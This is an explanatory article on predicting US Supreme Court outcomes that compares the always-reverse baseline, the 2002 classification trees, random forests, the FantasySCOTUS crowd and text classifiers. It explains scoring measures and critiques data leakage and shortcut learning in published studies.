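# Predicting US Supreme Court outcomes from text: what the models can and cannot tell a practising lawyer

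## The Court, its documents and the measures of a good forecast

Supreme Court prediction is the attempt to forecast which side will win a case before the US Supreme Court rules on it. The Court's nine justices, appointed for life, review the judgments of lower courts. Its working year, the October Term (OT), is named after the year it begins, so OT2024 ran from October 2024 to mid-2025. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) traces computational work on the justices' votes back to the 1940s and 1950s. The newer systems work from text. Some are classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels (here "affirm" or "reverse"). Others are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and which researchers then prompt, or train further, to make predictions.

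Lawyers cared about prediction long before they had computers. In his 1897 essay "The Path of the Law", Oliver Wendell Holmes considered law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who has no interest in morality and wants only to know what a court will do to him. By law, Holmes wrote, he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Legal philosophers have objected to this definition ever since. H. L. A. Hart complained that it left out everyone who accepts legal rules as a guide to their own conduct. But prediction is a good part of a lawyer's job. A client who has lost on appeal wants to know whether going further is worth the fee, and a client who has won may want to settle before the justices take up the case.

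### One case from judgment to database

A forecast, strictly speaking, is a prediction made only from material that existed before the decision. The relevant dates are easiest to follow in a single case, such as *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, which concerned federal limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates.

In 2024 the Sixth Circuit, one of the thirteen federal courts of appeals, upheld the limits. Its opinion is the first detailed document a forecaster can use, since it contains the facts, the legal question and the reasoning that the justices will later accept or reject. The losing side (the petitioner) then filed a petition for a writ of certiorari (cert), asking the Court to use its discretion to hear the case. The winning side (the respondent) may file a brief in opposition. Most cases end at this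 point. In OT2024 the Court considered 4,021 petitions and granted 68 of them, or 1.7%, by the Harvard Law Review's annual count, *The Statistics* (2025). For litigants too poor to pay the filing fee, the rate was 0.2%.

The Court granted this petition in June 2025. A grant is a short order, usually without reasons, but nothing else on the docket changes the odds as much. It moved the Sixth Circuit's judgment from a group in which about 97 in 100 are left untouched to one in which more than 70 in 100 are overturned. The case was now a merits case, which the Court has agreed to decide after full briefing and, usually, oral argument. Over the following months the parties filed their main briefs, and outsiders with an interest in the result could file amicus ("friend of the court") briefs.

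On December 9, 2025 the justices heard oral argument, and the Court published a transcript. The public learns almost nothing more until the ruling, because the justices vote in private, but the time the Court takes to decide is somewhat informative. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, noticed that the ten quickest decisions of each recent term had nearly all been unanimous, so they included the time since argument in their model. Stiglitz leaves this out to get a prediction on the day the argument ends. Either choice is defensible, but a lawyer who has to advise a client in December can use only Stiglitz's prediction, because the other depends on how long the Court goes on to take.

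The Court reversed the Sixth Circuit on June 30, 2026 by six votes to three, holding that the limits violate the First Amendment, as Ballotpedia's *Robe & Gavel* (2026) reported. Anything written about the case since then is after-the-fact text, including news stories, summaries on legal websites and the opinion itself, which the Court posts at once and later replaces with an edited version. A summary from July 2026 may describe only events of 2024 and still be useless for a forecast, because its writer knew who had won when choosing which facts to mention.

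Language models add a less visible problem. If a model's training text runs past June 2026, it may include the ruling, even when the researcher supplies only the briefs. Researchers call it leakage when information about the answer reaches a model through its training data or its inputs.

The last text to appear is the case's entry in the Supreme Court Database, the hand-coded record of cases and votes from which most prediction models take their labels. The database goes back to 1791 and has up to 240 variables for each case, including the parties, the court below, the political direction of the lower court's ruling and the legal issue, which alone has 384 possible codes. Katz and colleagues consider it the best record of its kind but acknowledge that it has serious limits. A team needs months to code a term, and the votes for October Term 2024 were not yet available when Stiglitz needed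 them, so the labels for that term came directly from the opinions.

The delay may also affect the codes themselves. Katz and colleagues sensibly require that every input be "knowable prior to the date of decision", but an input can meet that rule even if it was recorded afterwards. A lawyer could have classified the issue in a case before the ruling. The coder who actually did so worked after it, and might have chosen another code without the opinion to hand.

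### Why the Court usually reverses

Affirming a lower court's judgment leaves it standing, and reversing overturns it. Vacating cancels the judgment, usually with an instruction that the lower court decide the case again under a corrected rule. *The Statistics* lists 59 cases that came up on certiorari and ended in a full opinion in OT2024. The Court reversed in 31, vacated in 13 and affirmed in 15. Most prediction models count "vacate" as "reverse", which gives a combined reversal rate of 44 in 59, or 75%.

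Counting vacated judgments as reversals hides a difference that matters to clients, because a client whose defeat the Court vacates gets a second chance and may lose again. *The Statistics* also counts a judgment that the Court reversed in part and affirmed in part as "reversed", so "affirm" means that the Court upheld the lower court's judgment in full.

The usual explanation for the imbalance, which Stiglitz gives, is selection. The justices take few cases and have little reason to review a ruling they already think correct. The long record fits this account. Katz and colleagues count 16,718 affirmances and 11,291 reversals from 1816 to 2015, and for much of that time the Court had to hear most of the appeals that reached it. Congress gave it broad control over its docket only in 1925. Since 2007, by Ballotpedia's figures, the Court has reversed in 71.4% of its cases.

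This is why every system should be compared with the always-reverse rule, which predicts reversal in every case and requires no legal knowledge. By Stiglitz's count, the rule was right in 41 of the 56 cases of OT2024 (73%) and on 65% of the individual votes. Its accuracy varies by circuit and by term. In OT2024 the Court overturned every judgment it reviewed from the First, Fourth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits but upheld three of the thirteen from the Fifth, according to SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025). The next term, the justices found fault with circuit judges less often, and lawyers said in Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* that the judges were probably becoming better attuned to the conservative majority. A model tested on one term therefore has to beat that term's reversal rate, not the average across terms.

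The Supreme Court decides few cases each term. According to its *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025), the justices heard argument in 73 cases in OT2024, disposed of 64 of them in 56 signed opinions, and issued four unsigned opinions in argued cases. SCOTUSblog counts between 52 and 59 decisions in recent terms, compared with more than 160 a year in the 1980s. In *How the Supreme Court expanded Trump’s power*, CNN's Fritze counted 58 for OT2025.

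These totals differ by a few cases between sources, mostly because of different counting rules. The *Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term* (Epstein, Martin and Nelson, 2025) leaves out unsigned opinions and counts several cases decided together as one. When a term has fewer than sixty cases, a difference of a few can affect a model's accuracy figure, so two figures for the same term are comparable only if they cover the same cases.

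Much of the Court's work falls outside all of these lists. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, counted 133 rulings by the full Court on emergency applications in October Term 2025. By June 2026, the Court had also overturned eight judgments summarily, without full briefing or argument (Vladeck, *Bonus 232*). A model built for merits cases is no use for predicting either kind of ruling.

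### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right, and studies report it in two ways. Vote-level accuracy scores each justice's vote separately, which gave Stiglitz 501 votes to test in OT2024. Case-level accuracy scores only whether the model picked the right outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the Court reverses by five votes to four, a model that gets eight justices right but wrongly predicts that one member of the majority will affirm has the case wrong. A model that always predicts nine votes to reverse would get the same case right despite misjudging four justices.

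A model can have high accuracy of either kind and still never predict one of the outcomes correctly. For example, if the Court reverses in 15 of a term's 20 cases and affirms in 5, a rule that always predicts reversal is 75% accurate but misses every affirmance. A hypothetical classifier that predicts "affirm" six times and is right in three of them is also 75% accurate, but it identifies three of the five affirmances.

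| Invented term of 20 cases | Always-reverse rule | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals identified (of 15) | 15 | 12 |
| Affirmances identified (of 5) | 0 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Precision for "affirm" | none: it never predicts one | 3 of 6 = 0.50 |
| Recall for "affirm" | 0 of 5 = 0 | 3 of 5 = 0.60 |
| F1 for "affirm" | 0 | 0.55 |
| F1 for "reverse" | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Average of the two F1 scores | 0.43 | 0.69 |

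Precision answers the question a lawyer would ask on receiving a prediction: when the model predicts "affirm", how often is it right? Recall runs the other way and gives the share of actual affirmances that the model found. Each can be had cheaply at the expense of the other. A model that predicts a single affirmance, in the most obvious case of the year, may have perfect precision and dreadful recall. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean,

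F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which stays close to the lower of the two figures. For a lawyer defending a judgment the table's second row is what counts, and there the always-reverse rule is worthless, although its accuracy equals the classifier's.

A single F1 score for a whole model averages its scores for "affirm" and "reverse", and the result depends on the method of averaging. A plain (or "macro") average gives both outcomes equal weight. A weighted average counts each in proportion to its frequency, so it penalises a model less for ignoring the rarer one. Stiglitz calculates that, for the cases of OT2024, the always-reverse rule would have scored 0.42 on the plain average and 0.62 on the weighted one. The plain average is biased too, since it gives five affirmances as much weight as fifteen reversals, and a model can raise its score by predicting more affirmances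 even if more of those predictions are wrong.

These measures all treat a prediction as a bare label, but clients usually want a probability, which has to be judged differently. A model is well calibrated if outcomes to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the predictions into bands (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), compare the average stated probability in each band with how often the predicted outcome happened, and average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of predictions in it. The result is called the expected calibration error. A forecaster can do well on this measure without reading any briefs. In the invented term, giving every petitioner a 75% chance would produce perfect calibration.

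The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way, because it also rewards telling cases apart. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome,

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²,

where N is the number of predictions, p is the stated probability of reversal and o is 1 if the Court reversed and 0 if it affirmed. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if reversal follows and 0.81 if it does not, so confident mistakes are expensive.

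Stiglitz compares models with a rule that always predicts reversal with 100% certainty, which scores 0.35 on the votes of OT2024. That baseline is easy to beat because no sensible forecaster would be certain every time. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal, the actual rate that term, would have scored about 0.23. The equivalent score for whole cases is about 0.20, whether the forecaster uses the term's own reversal rate or Ballotpedia's average since 2007. A model has to score below 0.23 on votes, or 0.20 on cases, before its probabilities reflect anything about the individual cases.

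## Forecasts that never read the case: the 2002 contest, the random forest and the crowd

The best-known attempts to beat the always-reverse rule used none of the documents in a case. Researchers reduced each case to a list of codes, such as the circuit it came from and the kind of party that had lost there, and looked for patterns in how the justices had voted on earlier cases with similar codes. A system that reads briefs or opinions has to beat these models as well to show that the text improves its predictions.

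### Eleven trees against 83 experts

Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal specialists for the cases argued in October Term 2002. All the predictions were made before oral argument. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004), a shorter account by the same four scholars, explains how the model and the specialists made their predictions.

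The model used six features: the circuit the case came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner (the federal government, say, or an employer), the type of respondent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner was challenging the constitutionality of a law or practice. The team coded the area of law and the direction of the lower court's ruling from the petitioner's brief, so a person had to read part of each case. Because the brief predated the decision, the codes could not reflect the outcome.

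The team used these features to build classification trees, which are chains of simple tests (was the ruling below liberal? is the petitioner an employer?) that end in a prediction. Software picks the tests by searching past cases for the splits that best separate one kind of vote from the other. The team used the 628 cases that the same nine justices had decided since Stephen Breyer joined the Court in 1994.

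The team built eleven decision trees. One predicted whether the Court would rule unanimously in the liberal direction, and another whether it would rule unanimously in the conservative direction. If exactly one of these predicted unanimity, that became the forecast. Otherwise the other nine trees, one per justice, predicted the individual votes, and some of these used other justices' predicted votes as inputs. The trees produced "liberal" or "conservative", not "affirm" or "reverse". According to the project's web page at Washington University in St. Louis, a predicted liberal vote counts as a vote to reverse when the lower court's ruling was conservative.

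The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote, predicted that she would vote to reverse whenever the lower court had ruled in a liberal direction, whatever the other facts of the case. Two affirmative action cases against the University of Michigan, *Grutter v. Bollinger* on the law school and *Gratz v. Bollinger* on the undergraduate college, had the same codes, so the model had to predict the same vote in both. O'Connor upheld the law school's admissions policy and rejected the college's. The model was right about *Gratz* and wrong about *Grutter*, and more training data would not have helped, because its inputs did not include the difference between the two policies.

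The 83 specialists were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 had clerked for a justice. Each predicted only cases in their own field, without conferring. They received the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, and could consult any other source.

The team scored 68 cases, after excluding eight that the Court had dismissed, divided evenly on or decided in a way that was hard to code. The model got 51 right, or 75%. The experts got 101 of their 171 predictions right, or 59%. A majority of the experts was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, and in the other seven the only two experts disagreed. The majority's accuracy was therefore 59% if ties count as errors and 66% if they are excluded. The experts predicted individual justices' votes slightly better than the model did, at 67.9% against 66.7%.

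The model predicted more cases correctly than the experts did, but not more votes, because it was better at predicting the votes that decided cases. The experts were most accurate on the justices at the ideological extremes and least accurate on those in the middle, and they did worst on O'Connor. The model did considerably better than the experts on O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and William Rehnquist. Large majorities of the experts said that the circuit, the petitioner and the respondent were unimportant to their predictions, although these were half of the model's inputs. Martin and colleagues suggest that the experts gave most weight to a few leading cases, as lawyers learn to do, while the model gave all 628 cases equal weight.

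The experts' knowledge did help in eight cases on "judicial power", mostly narrow points of procedure. One was *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, about whether a statute stopped a defendant from moving a lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The model was also wrong in *Lawrence v. Texas*, the most famous case of the term, where it predicted that the Court would uphold a state law against gay sex. Two of the three experts correctly predicted a 6–3 reversal. In *Press Room Predictions* (2004), Linda Greenhouse wrote that this "gaffe" raised doubts about whether the modelling was worth the effort.

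The 75% comes with two qualifications. The team found a bug in the code that turned the trees into predictions, so the forecasts it first posted online were not the model's true output, and the published score is based on the corrected ones. This is probably harmless because the trees themselves did not change, but the public could not have read all the scored forecasts at the time. The more important problem is that Martin and colleagues compare the model with the experts but not with a rule that always predicts reversal. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2014), in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, found that the annual reversal rate ranged from 50% to 77.5% between 1953 and 2013, so a score of 75% could be much better than that rule or slightly worse, depending on the year.

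### Two centuries of votes

The 2002 trees worked for one set of nine justices, which changed in 2005. Katz and colleagues wanted a model that could handle any term, including those in which justices die or retire. In their 2014 paper and a larger study covering 1816 to 2015, they replaced single trees with large collections of trees.

Changing a few training cases can give a single tree quite different tests. The larger study uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the votes and chooses each test from a random subset of the features. For each term, Katz and colleagues trained the forest only on earlier terms, predicted every vote, and counted a case as a reversal if more justices were predicted to reverse than to affirm. They added five trees each year and started a new forest whenever the Court's membership changed. Every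 term since 1816 served once as a held-out term, meaning a later term the model had not seen in training.

The inputs came from the Supreme Court Database and included most of the 2002 features and many others, such as the month of argument, what the lower court had done and how the case reached the Court. The team turned each possible code into its own yes-or-no column, which produced 1,501 columns. They also calculated summaries of past behaviour, such as how often a justice had voted to reverse, how often the justice had dissented, and how far the justice's usual political direction was from that of the ruling under review. In the 2014 version, which used similar summaries, the features of the case itself supplied only about 23% of the predictive power, and trends in past voting supplied most of the rest.

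Over the two centuries, the forest predicted 70.2% of cases and 71.9% of votes correctly, although the team's own breakdown of the votes by outcome gives a vote accuracy nearer 70%. The Court usually affirmed for most of this period, so the always-reverse rule would have been right in only about 40% of cases and is too easy to beat. Katz and colleagues therefore built a harder baseline, which predicts whichever outcome was more common over the previous ten years. They chose ten years after seeing the whole record, because that length gave close to the best possible result, an advantage no real forecaster would have had.

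The baseline scored 67.5% on cases and 66.2% on votes, so the forest's margin on cases was 2.7 percentage points. Over some 28,000 cases, a gap of that size is unlikely to be luck, but in a term of 56 cases it amounts to one or two extra correct predictions. The advantage may be even smaller for today's Court, because the forest lost ground to both the ten-year baseline and the always-reverse rule after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005. Katz and colleagues reported that the Roberts Court looked less predictable than its immediate predecessors, but they could not say whether the Court had changed in a lasting way.

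The 2014 version gives a better idea of what a lawyer would gain, since it covers only 1953 to 2013, when reversal was already the norm. It was right in 5,370 of 7,700 cases (69.7%), while always predicting reversal would have been right in 5,077 (65.9%). The model's advantage was 293 cases in sixty years, or about five a year, when the Court decided more than twice as many cases as it does now. The model predicted "affirm" 1,242 times and was right in 767 of them (62%). It missed the other 1,856 affirmances, so a lawyer defending a judgment would have had a correct prediction in fewer than three of every ten cases that the respondent won.

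### Inputs that a forecaster would not have

Some of the forest's inputs strain Katz and colleagues' rule against using anything unknown before the decision. One is the time since argument, and the 2014 model used the month of decision in much the same way. They defend both inputs by arguing that anyone could rerun the model each day while a case is pending, so it would have the correct value on the morning of the ruling.

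That is true only of the prediction made that morning. Every case in the training data is recorded with its final interval, so the model learns that a value of 40 days means the Court decided the case in 40 days, often unanimously. A pending case also has a value of 40 on its fortieth day, so the model treats it as a quick, easy case even if the Court takes another three months to decide it. The forecaster cannot correct for this, because the Court announces the days on which it may issue opinions but not which cases it will decide. The published accuracy is therefore that of the last prediction for each case, and nobody knows at the time which prediction is the last.

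Two further inputs look worse, although the problem is harder to spot. One is the reason for granting cert. The Court's order granting a case usually gives no reason, and the Supreme Court Database defines this variable as the reason, "if any, that the Court gives", which usually appears in the opinion. The other is disagreement in the lower court. According to the definitions published by the CORGIS Dataset Project, a collection of data for teaching, this variable records whether the Supreme Court's majority opinion *mentioned* a dissent below. A lawyer can easily find out whether a judge below dissented, but can't know before the decision whether the opinion will mention it. Both variables are coded from text written after the fact, so leakage is possible even in a model that takes no text as input.

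### The crowd

Human forecasters can use more than the codes. In 2009 Josh Blackman, a law professor and co-author of the random forest model, launched FantasySCOTUS, an online league where anyone can predict each justice's vote and earn points for correct answers. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analysed 636,859 predictions made in the league by 7,284 people on 425 cases over six terms, from OT2011 to OT2016.

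The paper is known for a case-level accuracy of 80.8%, but a simple majority of all the players was right in 66.4% of cases, against 64.6% for the always-reverse rule, a gain of about eight cases in six years. The simple majority erred in an unusual direction, since its F1 score for reversals implies that it correctly predicted about four in five of the affirmances but fewer than three in five of the reversals. Most players apparently did not know or did not trust the base rate of reversals.

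The team then tried to identify the good players. Following the player with the best record so far was no improvement (65.7%), because early in a contest the leader may be someone who has guessed two cases correctly. Requiring at least five earlier predictions raised the figure to 72.8%. The 80.8% came from combining the forecasts of the 22 best players with at least five predictions, giving more weight to those ranked higher.

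This was the best of 277,201 crowd models that the team tried, which varied in crowd size, required experience and weights. Each model used only what was known about the players at the time of each decision, but choosing the best model required hindsight, because nobody in 2011 could have known which would do best by 2017. Katz and colleagues report results for the whole range. The average model beat the always-reverse rule by 9.5 points, and all but eight models beat it. The average accuracy was about 74%, which is roughly what someone who had picked a reasonable model at the start could have expected.

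The crowd also had an advantage over the experts of 2002, who had to answer before oral argument. Players can revise their predictions until shortly before the ruling, after hearing the justices' questions and reading other people's views of them. In OT2024 the crowd got 76.36% of 55 cases right, down from 83.05% a term earlier, according to *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), Blackman's post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Muzyka, a master's student in political science with no legal training, relied mainly on oral argument and listened for friendly questions, on the theory that justices rarely help the side they will vote against. He scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points. At ten points a vote, that is 98% of votes, which is hard to reconcile with Blackman's later remark that the best players got up to 85% of cases right.

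### The old systems on a recent term

All of these results except the crowd's are old, and the Court has changed since. Stiglitz retrained both algorithms and ran them on October Term 2024 as baselines for a language model trained on case documents.

| OT2024 | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always-reverse rule | 65% | 73% |
| 2002 classification trees, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest, retrained | 68% | 75% |
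| Random forest, only inputs known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |

Both algorithms differ from the originals. Stiglitz trained the forest on votes since 1946 instead of 1791. The trees needed more changes because the present nine justices had sat together for only two terms before OT2024. Trained on those two terms alone, the trees predicted 70% of cases correctly. Stiglitz improved on this by training them on every case since Elena Kagan joined the Court in 2010 and removing the links between one justice's vote and another's.

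Even with this help, the trees predicted slightly fewer cases correctly than a rule that needs no data. The forest beat the rule by one case, 42 of 56 against 41, but lost that lead when Stiglitz restricted it to what a forecaster would know at argument. A difference of one case is too small to show whether the excluded inputs are useful. Both algorithms beat the rule on votes by about three percentage points, or some 15 of 501 votes.

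The crowd led by 16 points on votes but called only 42 of its 55 cases correctly, about two more than expected from the always-reverse rule. Its advantage was smaller on cases because much of what the crowd knows is who will dissent, which adds correct votes without changing the predicted winner. That knowledge helps an advocate decide which justice to address, but it is much less useful to a client who only wants to know whether the judgment will stand.

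Blackman no longer defends the algorithm, and the league survives mostly as a novelty. After Justice Alito joked at oral argument about asking an AI model to decide the case, Blackman responded in *Justice Alito* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that AI had "completely obliterated all of our work" and that an AI agent would now be far more accurate. The post gives no figures, so this is only Blackman's opinion, though Blackman has good reason to favour the older system. Blackman also believes that the Court has become more predictable with its newer members, whereas the random forest study found the opposite for the early Roberts years.

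Blackman gave up on the algorithm because he decided that about 70% accuracy did not justify the hours spent coding each new case by hand before each prediction. A model that takes the documents themselves as input removes most of that labour, whether or not its predictions are better.

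## Classifiers trained on case summaries and opinions

A text classifier converts each document into numbers, and a statistical model then looks for patterns associated with affirmance or reversal in earlier cases. Four teams tried this on the US Supreme Court between 2017 and 2023, but only two used any text that certainly existed before the ruling.

### From a document to a label

Researchers label each decided case with the outcome the model should learn, such as "affirm" or "reverse". The simplest way to turn the documents into numbers is to count words. This produces a table with a row for each case and a column for each word in the collection, where each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in that case's document. Short phrases (n-grams) can have columns too, so that "probable cause" is counted separately from "probable" and "cause". The table keeps no other information about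 word order.

Raw counts give too much importance to words that occur everywhere. A common correction, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), multiplies each count by a measure of the word's rarity:

weight = count in this document × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

In a collection of 1,000 opinions, using natural logarithms, if "court" occurs in every opinion, its weight is always zero, because log(1,000/1,000) is zero. If "warrant" occurs six times in one opinion and appears in 200 opinions overall, its weight in that opinion is 6 × log(1,000/200), or 9.7. If "trailer" also occurs six times in that opinion but appears in only ten overall, its weight is 6 × log(1,000/10), or 27.6.

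A linear classifier then multiplies each weight by a coefficient and adds up the results. A total above zero means "reverse", and one below zero means "affirm". Training searches for coefficients that correctly classify as many of the labelled cases as possible. Logistic regression converts the total into a probability, while a support vector machine uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

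Word counts treat "car" and "automobile" as unrelated. Word embeddings avoid this by representing each word as a list of perhaps 100 numbers, learned from the words that usually surround it, so words with similar uses get similar lists. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, also uses the rest of the sentence, so "bar" gets different numbers in a case about liquor and a case about lawyers' discipline. But it accepts only about 510 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and most court documents are much longer.

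A model with thousands of columns and a few thousand cases can fit its training data by accident, for instance by associating a particular surname with winning. Researchers therefore test it on cases they kept out of training. If they pick those cases at random, the model may learn from rulings of 2015 before it labels a case from 2005. Holding out the latest terms instead avoids this. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, a study of the European Court of Human Rights, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) warn that most published scores are too optimistic because they come from random subsets, and performance drops on later judgments.

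### Fact summaries from Oyez

*JUSTICE* (Alsayed, Syed and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset built from Oyez, a website that publishes recordings and summaries of Supreme Court cases. Oyez had 8,209 cases, but many had missing or incorrect information, and 2,384 were left after cleaning. The model's input was the names of the two parties and Oyez's "facts of the case", a summary that averaged 189 words and could be as short as 13. The model was trained to predict whether the first party (the petitioner) or the second won.

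The first party had won 2,114 of these cases, or 89%. That share should have raised doubts about the data, since the Court reversed at most 77.5% of its cases in any year from 1953 to 2013. In the later and larger *Super-SCOTUS* dataset (Fang, Cohn and colleagues, 2023), petitioners won 64% of 4,133 cases from 1955 to 2002. Either the cleaning of the smaller dataset removed most of the respondents' victories or many of its labels are wrong.

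Alsayed and colleagues corrected the imbalance in two steps. First they increased the 270 second-party victories to 1,350 by adding copies in which BERT replaced about half the words of the facts but kept the nouns. Then they added a copy of every case with the parties' names swapped and the label reversed. This produced 6,928 rows, divided equally between the two outcomes, and they used 20% of them for testing.

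Seven simple models voting together got 62% of the test rows right. The best single model, which labels a case by finding its three closest matches in the training data, got 68%. Both figures look respectable because mirroring reduces the accuracy of always predicting a reversal to 50%. On the original 2,384 cases, that rule would have been right 89% of the time.

The first party is the one that persuaded the justices to take the case, and the Court usually rules for that side, so the team was also wrong to justify mirroring by saying that a party's position "has no bearing on the outcome". Mirroring also makes the facts almost useless to models that add up word weights, such as logistic regression. Each set of facts appears once with the first party winning and once with the second, so the words in it favour neither side and the model can learn only from the parties' names. It may learn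 that the United States tends to win, but not how facts about a search warrant affect the result.

The reworded copies may also have inflated the scores. The 270 multiplied cases and their mirror images account for 2,700 of the 6,928 rows. If the team chose the test rows at random after adding the copies, almost every one of these rows in the test set had a near-duplicate in the training data, with the same parties in the same order and the same winner. A model that recognised the duplicates and guessed at random on the rest would score between 69% and 70%. The mirror images would have misled such a model on some of the other rows, so this does not prove that the 68% came from recognising duplicates, but the published results do not rule it out.

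The two teams disagree about who wrote the facts. Alsayed and colleagues call them "absolute, neutral" and credit them to the court clerk. Fang and colleagues credit an editorial team at Justia, a legal publisher that helps to run Oyez. This is surely right, since the Court's clerk does not write summaries for a website. It is harder to tell when the summaries were written. Oyez went online in the 1990s, so its summaries of earlier cases were written after the rulings. The site also posts facts for pending cases, and some of those summaries may predate the ruling, but neither team reports when an editor wrote or last revised each one.

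*Using NLP to Model U.S. Supreme Court Cases* (Lockard, Slater and Sucrese, 2023), a study from Southern Methodist University, also describes a model trained on the facts of each case. Its F1 score was 0.324 and its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.68. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome it is predicting than to a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, so 0.68 means that the model separates the outcomes to some extent.

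The F1 score depends on the model's cutoff between the two labels and on how rare the outcome is. Suppose 10 of 100 cases have the outcome of interest and the model flags 27 cases, 6 of them correctly. Its F1 is 0.324 and its accuracy is 75%, but never flagging anything would be 90% accurate. Always predicting an outcome that makes up a share p of the cases gives an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p), which is higher than 0.324 when p is above about 19%. Affirmances made up 27% of the cases in OT2024, so always predicting "affirm" would have given an F1 of 0.42 for affirmances. Lockard and colleagues conclude that the model can tell the two outcomes apart but that such models need more research before anyone uses them at the Court. The two scores do not show whether the model beat the always-reverse rule, because neither measures accuracy.

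### Three tasks called "prediction"

The uncertainty about dates matters because the same algorithm can do three different tasks, depending on the text it receives. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) gives each task a name. Outcome identification finds a verdict stated in the text. Outcome-based judgement categorisation sorts text written after the decision by outcome, with the verdict removed. Outcome forecasting predicts the outcome using only material from before the decision.

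Researchers have called all three "prediction", but very few have done the third. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict the decisions of courts around the world. Only 12 used suitable data, and seven of those used text.

Categorisation can look close enough to forecasting, since in both cases the model never sees the verdict. An invented case shows the difference. Police search a man's trailer without a warrant and find drugs. The lower court upholds the search, and he takes the case to the Supreme Court. If the Court reverses, the majority opinion might describe the facts like this:

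> Officers watched petitioner's trailer for eleven days. A magistrate was on call throughout, but no one telephoned. At 4 a.m. six officers entered the trailer, where petitioner's two children were asleep.

If the Court affirms, the opinion might describe the same night like this:

> Petitioner had moved his trailer twice in eleven days. Officers watched three buyers come and go. On the last night they saw him hitch the trailer to a truck, and they searched it before he could drive away.

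Both accounts could be accurate, and most readers could guess the ruling from either, though neither mentions it. Each writer has picked facts that support the ruling, so the magistrate appears where the Court is about to hold that the officers had time to ask for a warrant, and the truck appears where it is about to hold that they did not. A classifier can use this pattern without any knowledge of search law, because "magistrate" and "asleep" will tend to appear in opinions that reverse and "truck" and "buyers" in opinions that affirm. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means scoring well by using a cue that accompanies the answer in the data but would be missing or misleading in real use. A lawyer handling the case before the ruling has the magistrate, the children, the buyers and the truck to consider, along with briefs in which each side plays down half of these facts.

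Medvedeva and McBride give three reasons why this happens in real judgments: the parties' accounts change during litigation, witnesses contradict their earlier statements, and a court reports only the facts that bear on the rule it has decided to apply. The Supreme Court rarely settles disputes of fact, so the first two reasons matter less there, but the third applies fully.

*The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a collection of UK employment tribunal cases, acknowledges the debate over the word "prediction" but keeps it, because explicit information about the outcome was removed, leaving only descriptions of the facts and claims. This is a good answer to the objection that the model merely finds the verdict in the text. It does not address the problem that a description written after the decision can hint at the outcome without stating it.

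*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) recommends running very crude predictors, such as the length of the input or single words, alongside the real model. If the length of a fact section predicts the winner, the data contain a cue that has little to do with the law. The paper also recommends comparing every score with baselines that can exploit such cues, which is a stricter test than comparing it with always predicting reversal.

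Under this scheme, *JUSTICE* is a categorisation study for most of its cases and possibly a forecasting study for a few recent ones, though nobody can identify which. The same classification applies to the Southern Methodist study if its facts are summaries of the same kind.

### Documents written before the ruling

An opinion from the court below was written before the Supreme Court ruled, so the outcome cannot have influenced its text. In *Affirm or Reverse?*, Agrawal, Ash and colleagues (2017) trained models on the text of about 4,300 federal appeals court decisions that the Supreme Court had reviewed. The Court had affirmed 34.7% of them, so always predicting reversal would be right about 65% of the time. The team did not rebalance these cases. It first tried holding out a quarter of the cases from every term for testing, but got better results by training on cases up to a certain term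 and testing on later terms, so it used that split. A split by date is the correct choice for forecasting, but the team should not have chosen it for its better results.

The best model using only the text was a random forest, the type of model Katz and colleagues used, trained on counts of short phrases. It was right 63.5% of the time, slightly less often than the always-reverse rule, and its AUC was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The F1 scores of 0.77 for the forest and 0.81 for a neural network using embeddings are for reversals, and always predicting reversal would score about 0.79. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that the network predicted "reverse" for most cases.

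Accuracy rose to 66.9% when the team added biographical details of the appeals court judges, such as their party affiliations. It reached 68.1% with three further features: what the appeals court had done with the trial court's ruling, whether any judge below had dissented, and the area of law. The abstract attributes the 68% to "circuit court case text", but the text alone did worse than guessing. The three-point lead over the rule is also less reliable than it appears, because the 65% describes the whole dataset rather than the later terms used for testing, and the area-of-law categories come from the Supreme Court Database, whose coders assign them after the ruling.

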